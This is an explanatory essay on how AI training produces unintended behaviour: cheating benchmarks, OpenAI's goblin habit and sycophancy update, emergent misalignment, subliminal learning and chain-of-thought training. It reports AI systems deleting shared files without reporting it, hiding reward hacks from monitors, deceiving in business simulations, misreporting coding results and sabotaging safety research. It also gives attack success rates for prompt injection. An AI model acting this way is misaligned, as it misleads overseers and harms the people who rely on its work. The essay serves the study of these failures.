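Researchers had picked the stories about evolved programs for being surprising, so nobody could tell from them how often things go wrong. Testers can now better estimate this by giving many models the same tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. It keeps the scenarios private so they don't end up in training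 data.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. In one run reported by Gray Swan and Faisal, an agent was supposed to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

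| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. With that much uncertainty, the order of the best few models may not mean much, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for it to explain. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and says it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

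OpenAI has produced at least two models that rarely cheat on these tasks, presumably as it intended, which is good evidence that training capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. But the high rates are evidence that writing the training procedure isn't enough to control what a model does. All these companies wrote training procedures for their models, so that can't explain the difference between a cheating rate of 0.8% and one of 62.8%.

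It is harder to tell why the models' cheating rates differ. A company with a high rate may have tried to prevent cheating and failed, or it may have put its effort into something else, and the table doesn't distinguish between the two. Differences between companies can't be the whole explanation, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Anthropic's newer Opus model cheated less than the older one, which might mean that the company found the problem and corrected it, but finished models differ in many ways at once. Langosco and colleagues could attribute the improvement they saw to varied coin positions because they had changed only that between training runs. Gray Swan had no such comparison for any of these models.

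A low rate on one test may not carry over to another. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, took unauthorised actions in simulated hacking tests more often than earlier OpenAI models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, quotes another tester's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding test. Neither model is in the table above, but both results are reasons not to treat a rate from 25 scenarios as a fixed property of a model, let alone of a company.

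Counting the cheats is also difficult. Testers usually rely on people or other language models to review what an agent did, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count for those loopholes much more trustworthy, but it can't count cheats that use other loopholes.

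An agent's surroundings can greatly change how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A developer who had tested them one at a time would have greatly underestimated how often they would cheat in a team. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents cheated.

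## Training accidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Gray Swan could count how often finished models cheated, but it couldn't examine the companies' training runs to find out why. The companies have the rewards, the data and the model's answers from different stages of training, so when a model picks up an odd habit, they can search for the part of the training procedure that produced it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published accounts of accidents they traced this way.

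### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward the company had written for another purpose.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Choosing it added instructions, called a *system prompt*, before the conversation. These described a playful, wise mentor who loved science and had to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also rewarded the model for answering in this style during reinforcement learning, without knowing that the reward was especially high for metaphors with creatures in them.

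OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. Staff were not very alarmed, because a word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

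A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time staff looked at which conversations mentioned goblins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

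The system prompt explained part of this, because it asked for playful language. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to score the answers with those words higher. Presumably a goblin metaphor is a fairly good sign of playfulness, so a reward meant to measure playfulness gives it a higher score.

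It was less obvious why people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality also saw goblins in their answers, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked both words during training and found that their rates with the prompt and without it rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 20 to 40 in every 1,000 answers, the rate without it would also roughly double, from 1 to 2 in every 4,000.

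This can happen for the same reason that training the two-weight model on the input (1, 1) also changed its answer to (1, 0): both answers depend on the weight w₁. A language model uses the same weights with or without the Nerdy prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. A model that mentioned goblins only with the Nerdy prompt would have received just as much reward, but the reward didn't require that restriction. The goblins elsewhere were a *side effect*, a change in behaviour outside the domain of the training. In experiments with small sets of training data, researchers have deliberately produced much more serious side effects.

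Reusing the model's answers can make such a habit grow. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a part of post-training, a model learns to imitate a chosen set of responses, some of which come from earlier models. If 1 answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and such answers are twice as likely as others to be chosen, then about 2 in 1,000 of the chosen answers will mention one. If the next model copies that rate and the process repeats, the figure reaches about 31 in 1,000 after five rounds, without anyone deciding to add goblins.

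When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also found that the model mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt to suppress the mentions. The habit was still in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that let users remove the instruction so that the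 goblins would reappear.

The company's explanation fits its evidence well, but the company did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. It is therefore hard to say how much of the spread came directly from the reward and how much came from the reused answers.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI had dealt with a more serious accident a year earlier. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

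OpenAI's engineers had combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Nobody had written a reward for flattery, but one change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

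A made-up example shows how changes that pass separate tests can do this. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives the candid answer 5 and the flattering answer 9. Training raises a weighted average of the two rewards.

| Weight on the main reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
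|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 70% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If the weight starts at 80% and each of two changes lowers it by ten percentage points, an engineer who tests either change alone will find that training still favours the candid answer. When both changes are made, training favours flattery. XCON's engineers had similar trouble with rules that were sensible individually.

OpenAI tested the combined update before launching it. The results on its standard tests generally looked good, but no test that could block a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward, so this trial was poorly suited to showing that the ratings were misleading. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.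 OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results than to their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company could correct the model this quickly because it didn't have to understand the fault first. It came to understand the fault later, in stages. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the first statement, in which the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May also explained how the changes had combined and described the gaps in the tests. Willison (2025), who had criticised the first statement as "relatively thin", compared the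 second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service goes down.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But reinforcement learning trains a model to follow the Model Spec only as far as the rewards reflect it, and here the combined rewards favoured sycophancy. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the figures look good.

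Restoring an old version worked because a single update had introduced the fault and the version before it was better. The goblins had built up over several models, so to remove them the same way, OpenAI would have had to give up whatever else had improved since GPT-5.1.

### What Claude lost with its business training

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, about six weeks after Opus 4.7. The new model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests, also describes a change in training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to other AI agents that try to exploit it. The company found that this training had contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

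A model that practises bargaining with others who try to deceive it may learn to be careful about whom it believes, as its designers want, but it may also learn that bluffing works.

The difference showed up, for example, in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had all used deceptive and power-seeking business practices. Opus 4.8 did not, but it earned much less. Anthropic reported that the model was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

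Opus 4.8 also did better on tests unrelated to trading. These results matter because Vending-Bench may reveal little about a model's honesty elsewhere. If the model can tell that it is playing a game, bluffing in a simulated business is arguably no worse than bluffing at poker. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical essay on the results, reports that the model left important failures out of its summaries of coding work 3.7% of the time, against 27.6% for Mythos Preview. It was also the first Claude model that never misreported flawed results in one of the tests, and its overconfidence was a tenth of Opus 4.7's. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment.

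Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting attacks while operating a computer, such as instructions hidden in a web page for the model to follow. When allowed 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's safeguards switched on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 was also more likely to begin a task on a computer without considering whether the purpose might be harmful.

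The missing training may explain all of this, since it was partly about resisting adversaries, but the two models also differ in other ways. Andon Labs found another possible cause for the drop in earnings. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of room and had to condense its notes more than twice as often, which may have made it forget things. At a lower setting it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

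The same caution applies to the improvement in honesty, because Anthropic trains all its models to be honest and may have become better at it. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the improvement "at least partly" to the omitted training, and asks which other fields of knowledge might make a model less honest. Nobody can answer that by reading a list of the skills in a training procedure, since business skills do not look like an obvious source of dishonest summaries of computer code.

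It is also unclear how much honesty the tests measured. UK AISI found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell tests from real use 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that deception and important omissions increased moderately when Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent its awareness of being in a test, so the model may be somewhat more honest when it recognises a test. But suppressing a meaningless pattern reduced the model's talk of tests about as much as suppressing those patterns did, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Charles Ofria had a simpler version of this problem when his digital organisms copied themselves slowly in his test environment and quickly everywhere else.

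The bad behaviour in the vending-machine business came back within months. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the next Opus model set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had found "no new concerning alignment properties". Both reports can be true, because earlier Claude models had also deceived people in the simulation. Anthropic had not necessarily restored the old training, since a more capable model might develop the same tactics in another way. But finding and removing one harmful part of the training procedure had not given Anthropic a reliable way to make a Claude model that is both honest and good at business.

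### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic ran the training they had meant to run and got behaviour they hadn't expected. Google's engineers accidentally ran a different training procedure from the one they had intended.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, called the *chain of thought*, partly to see whether a model is cheating. If they penalise a model for what it writes there, it may learn to leave out evidence of cheating, so Google avoids such penalties. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the chain of thought.

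Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. During the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

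Anyone monitoring only the words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If hacks rose in proportion to those features, for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46.

A hypothetical example shows why a penalty in the wrong place does this. A model earns 1 point for passing a coding test. It passes 40% of the time if it works honestly and every time if it takes a shortcut. Its developers can subtract 0.8 points either for taking a shortcut or for mentioning one. The table gives the average reward in each case.

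| What the model does | Penalty for the shortcut | Penalty for the mention |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 0.2 | 1 |

With the first penalty, honest work earns the most. With the second, silent shortcuts do, and training will make them more common whether or not anything in the model amounts to a plan to hide them. (The first penalty assumes that the developers can recognise every shortcut without reading the reasoning, which is seldom possible.)

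Google also compared the run with a similar one in which the reward process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that second run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison is better evidence of a cause than OpenAI had for the spread of its goblins, although the effect might be larger or smaller in a full-sized model.

Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the process that assigned rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had already noticed a separate error of the same kind in Opus 4.6's training.

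Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought that someone could probably have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the reward process received. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that 100 random episodes would all miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error affected fewer than 1 sample in 10,000, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also suggested an automated, large-scale check that alters only the written reasoning and tests whether the reward changes.

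Redwood doubted that these errors were the main reason Claude models leave things out of their reasoning. Even so, an accident like this can do harm beyond its immediate effect on behaviour, because it makes a model's reasoning less reliable as a tool for finding other accidents. The goblins were easier to notice because they appeared in the answers, which anyone could read.

### Finding the cause afterwards

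These accidents support two views of how much control the companies have. On the more favourable view, the companies did what good engineers do by finding a cause in something people had written or chosen, and changing it. Having written the training procedure helped them a great deal, because only OpenAI could look up which reward had favoured the goblins users complained about, and only Anthropic could leave out part of Claude's training.

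On the less favourable view, the companies had everything they needed to foresee these results but didn't. OpenAI had the Nerdy reward and its scores from the beginning, but took about four months after first measuring the goblins to find the connection, and by then the next model was already in training. The company also released GPT-4o despite having a written rule against sycophancy, a set of tests and a warning from its own experts.

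Both views seem right to me about different parts of control, but the favourable one depends on how easy the fault was to notice. "Goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count. If the Nerdy reward had instead made ChatGPT slightly too ready to agree that a mole was harmless, there would have been no odd word to search for, and few users would have known that anything was wrong. After the sycophancy update, OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems, which means that some users encounter these problems before the company notices them.

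The companies found the cause of every accident described here, but this doesn't show how often they find the cause. They can't report an accident they haven't noticed, and they have less reason to write about one they can't explain. If a company had twenty accidents, noticed ten and explained four, the public might well read about only the four it explained.

Companies also choose how prominently to report an accident. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.8 presented honesty as one of the most prominent improvements but did not mention the training the company had dropped. Anthropic disclosed that in a 244-page system card. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse until September 2026, when news came out that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test. Sometimes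 a company has no choice, as when xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts on a social network in 2025. Otherwise, a company with several published accidents may have had more of them than its rivals, or it may have looked harder and been more willing to report what it found.

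## Training data with effects nobody expected

The companies had to look for the causes of their accidents in training runs that changed many things at once. Researchers can isolate side effects more easily by fine-tuning a finished model on one small dataset and comparing its behaviour before and after. This is also a fairer test of whether choosing the training data lets people predict the result, because the researchers have chosen every example and can read them all.

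### Insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for simple code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that the researchers came across the result by accident while studying whether models can describe habits picked up in training. The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was fair. But it also rated its alignment, roughly how well it shares human values, at only 40, so the researchers began asking it about other things.

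When researchers asked the model for its wish, it said it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. When a user wrote that they'd had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. None of the training examples were about killing anyone. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways.

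Owain Evans, one of the team, presented the measurements in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected neutral questions, such as a request for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and 5.9% of the time to a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and the small GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them substantially more often than GPT-4o.

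These rates are hard to compare with other researchers' figures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on who or what judges the answers, the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned, and which questions the researchers ask. The 20% and the 5.9% come from the same experiment and differ only because the researchers asked different questions.

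The team also ran controls to find out what in the data caused the misalignment. Models trained on secure code showed none, so training on code was not enough to cause it. The team also compared the insecure-code model with models that other training had made willing to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model mostly refused such requests, but it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than those models did.

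In the most informative control, the assistant's answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on this version showed almost no misalignment. An engineer who checked only the code would have found the two datasets equally flawed.

A year later, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that models trained on this control data could also give misaligned answers. They asked GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version the usual questions, but wrapped each question in wording like that of the training data, about preparing materials for a class. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the wrapper stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper, and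 GPT-4o models trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3%.

### How far the effect extends, and how well it can be undone

Many datasets besides insecure code do this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each dataset produced more misalignment than insecure code had. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and subtle errors are also harder to catch when checking the data.

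Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for inaccurate answers. Since a reward carries so little information, they took this as a sign that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

Their results on more realistic data were less alarming. Models fine-tuned on material written by people became broadly misaligned only if they were already slightly misaligned or the training left them slightly incoherent. The most dramatic results come from datasets in which every answer is bad, which few developers would train on by mistake.

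Correcting the model also looked easy at first. After training a model on insecure code, Wang and colleagues needed just 200 good examples to remove all the misalignment their test could detect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found an almost immediate recovery, but traced it largely to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly switch the same model between misaligned and aligned.

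Some repairs also only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its suggestions were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code.

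Training on good data after the bad data worked better. With 10,000 good examples, the rate fell to about 0.4% even when the prompt asked for Python. The developers of such a model could therefore correct most of the fault, but to detect the rest they would have to think to ask about fishing trips or request an opinion in the form of computer code.

### Bird names, soup and owls

A careful reader would have found something wrong with the training data in the experiments so far, but other datasets contain no bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For instance, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. They called this kind of result *weird generalisation*.

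In a more worrying case, the researchers wrote 90 questions and answers about someone's tastes and life, such as a favourite composer. Each answer was harmless and could apply to many people, but together they matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The researchers put a distinctive formatting instruction in all 90 questions and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. After training on this mix, GPT-4.1 answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name with that formatting. It also gave Hitler's views on politics, which the researchers had kept out of the data. Without the formatting, it behaved normally.

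In an interview by Qureshi (2026), Evans explained that a filter that judges one example at a time will pass all 90, because no single detail, such as liking Wagner, identifies Hitler. The model learned enough history in pre-training to connect the combination to him. A person might recognise it too, but Evans's team got a similar effect with early American presidents, whose tastes in food and music few people know.

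In *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Researchers gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers associated with owls and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. It also occurs in tiny neural networks, so it doesn't depend on language.

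The two-weight model, which answers w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how something like this is possible. Its answer to the input (1, 0) stands for liking owls, and its answer to (1, 1) stands for writing numbers. The teacher and student both start with weights (0.5, 0.5), so both answer 0.5 to the owl question. Training the teacher to answer 1 instead moves its weights to (1, 0.5), which also changes its answer to the number question from 1 to 1.5.

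The student now trains only on the number question, learning to copy the teacher's answer of 1.5. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, to 0.75, so its answer to the owl question rises from 0.5 to 0.75, halfway to the teacher's. A student that started with weights of (1, 1) would have answered 2 to the number question, so copying the teacher would lower its weights, and its answer to the owl question would fall from 1 to 0.75. Whether the student picks up the teacher's preference therefore depends on its starting weights as well as the data.

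Companies often train smaller, cheaper models on the output of larger ones. If the larger model has an unwanted trait, the smaller one may pick it up even if the company deletes every output that shows the trait.

### Cheating that spread to sabotage

All of these researchers chose their data solely for an experiment. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied something that could happen in an ordinary training run. They let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and it began to misbehave in other ways. According to Evans, the model tried to sabotage safety research while helping with a real codebase. When asked about its goals, it wrote in its chain of thought that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then answered that its goal was to be helpful.

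OpenAI found only some of the same effects in its experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not broad misalignment. The two companies used different models and methods, so it isn't clear how often learning to cheat leads to broad misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a remedy, which researchers call *inoculation prompting*. They told the model in its training instructions that cheating on the coding tasks was acceptable. The model could still cheat, but this led to substantially less misbehaviour of other kinds. Anthropic has used the technique in training its commercial models.

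This is surprising, because most people would expect permission to cheat to make a model worse. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the model to a child who plays a bully in a school play. The child learns to bully if adults praise the bullying, but learns to act if they praise the performance.

The remedy has the same weakness as diluting the data. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most training runs, the model rarely or never called itself Hitler without such an instruction. With the instruction, it did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also often led the model to call itself Hitler. The model had apparently linked the behaviour to the instruction's wording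 more than to its meaning.

The weakness may be smaller in practice, because companies that use reinforcement learning train a model on its own answers, often with its reasoning included. Dubiński and colleagues found that both features tended to reduce the hidden misalignment. When the training instruction was repeated, one GPT-4.1 model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own answers, and about 22% after training on another model's.

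### A change of character or ordinary similarity

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer the first of two main explanations for these effects, the *persona selection model*. In pre-training, a language model learns to imitate many characters, because predicting a novel or an argument on a web forum requires some idea of how the people in it would behave. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what sort of character would give that answer to the question in the example. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

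Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98 in 100 of the assistants a model can simulate mean well and 2 in 100 are malicious. The well-meaning ones accidentally leave a security hole in 1% of their programs, and the malicious ones leave one in 50%. One insecure program, supplied without warning, multiplies the odds of malice by 50, from 2:98 to about even. A second raises the probability of malice to about 98%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would probably have supplied it, so the odds would stay at 2:98. Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but something like it would explain why the teaching version was so much safer.

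Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this inside the models. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, and looked for those that had strengthened most after training on bad answers. One, which they called the toxic persona, also occurs when the model is given quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern in the ordinary GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

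Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give the second explanation, which doesn't involve characters, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that these models generalise in the ordinary way, so training changes a model's answer to a question more if the question resembles the training data. They used each model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far several hundred prompts from real users were from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, the models gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the nearer of any two prompts always got the more harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

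The two explanations predict different behavior from a model trained on insecure code. If training has changed the model's character, it should give misaligned answers wherever that character would. If misalignment spreads according to similarity to the training data, misaligned answers should become less common as questions get less like requests for code. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models told to be evil. The fine-tuned models misbehaved less on prompts that were less like their training data, but the models told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, also cut the misalignment by about half on average, though the content was the same.

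They also questioned whether the same internal pattern causes misalignment in every case. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment pattern lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the pattern they had found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both models had taken on the same evil character, one would expect either removal to reduce misalignment.

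The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. They also found that adding a few random characters or words to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, and distance did not reliably predict these changes.

Distance can help predict which questions a model will answer badly, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to answers in favor of enslaving humans rather than, for example, more spelling mistakes. The persona selection model does explain this, but it has more trouble with the fish recipes, since few characters are kind in general and murderous only when the topic is the sea. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn different characters for different contexts. That may be true, but an explanation that allows a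 new character for every context can fit almost any result, which makes it less useful for prediction.

Both explanations may be partly right. Evans combined early versions of them in his talk, arguing that the training examples favoured a more malicious assistant and that nothing in the data countered this on unrelated topics. In the 2026 interview he still said that "we don't have a full explanation". Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

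### A search for surprising datasets

Any such theory should let someone predict a dataset's effects by reading it, but researchers had only dozens of known cases to test theories on. They had found some by accident, such as the business training that contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, and had built others by hand. In *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search and produced 6,575 datasets.

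They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, recommending drunk driving, acting distressed and writing as if in the nineteenth century. They then looked for datasets that met three criteria:

- *Elicitation*: fine-tuning on the dataset makes a model show the behaviour more often than before. Another language model judges the answers, and the rate has to rise above the range of uncertainty around the original rate.
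- *Naturalness*: the dataset reads like ordinary post-training data. A language model sees two datasets at a time and picks the more ordinary one, and the results give each dataset a rating, much like a chess player's.
- *Surprisingness*: a reader would not expect the side effect. Language models read the dataset and guess what it will do, and the more often they guess wrong, the higher it scores.

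These criteria conflict. The easiest way to make a model recommend drunk driving is to train it on answers that do so, but such a dataset would be neither natural nor surprising.

One of their four search methods was a form of evolution, like the searches that produced Sims's falling creatures. The computer keeps a collection of short descriptions of datasets, and for each one a language model writes out about 150 questions and answers. The computer fine-tunes a small model on them, measures how often the behaviour appears, and combines this figure, E, with a score b for naturalness and surprise. The fitness is roughly

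b^0.8 × E^0.2.

The powers make b count for more than E. A dataset with b at 0.95 and E at only 0.1 has a fitness of about 0.61, while one with both at 0.5 has a fitness of 0.5. A language model then makes small changes to the better descriptions, and the process repeats. Another method used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the data, and the other two adapted techniques from research on subliminal learning.

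Ye and colleagues expected the search to find ways of fooling its judges, so they used cheaper judges for the search and tested the results with more capable ones it hadn't used. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 still increased the target behaviour. They didn't require a minimum score for naturalness or surprise at this stage, so the final collection includes some datasets that look odd or have effects that are easy to guess. But the judges scored many as highly for naturalness as real training data. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

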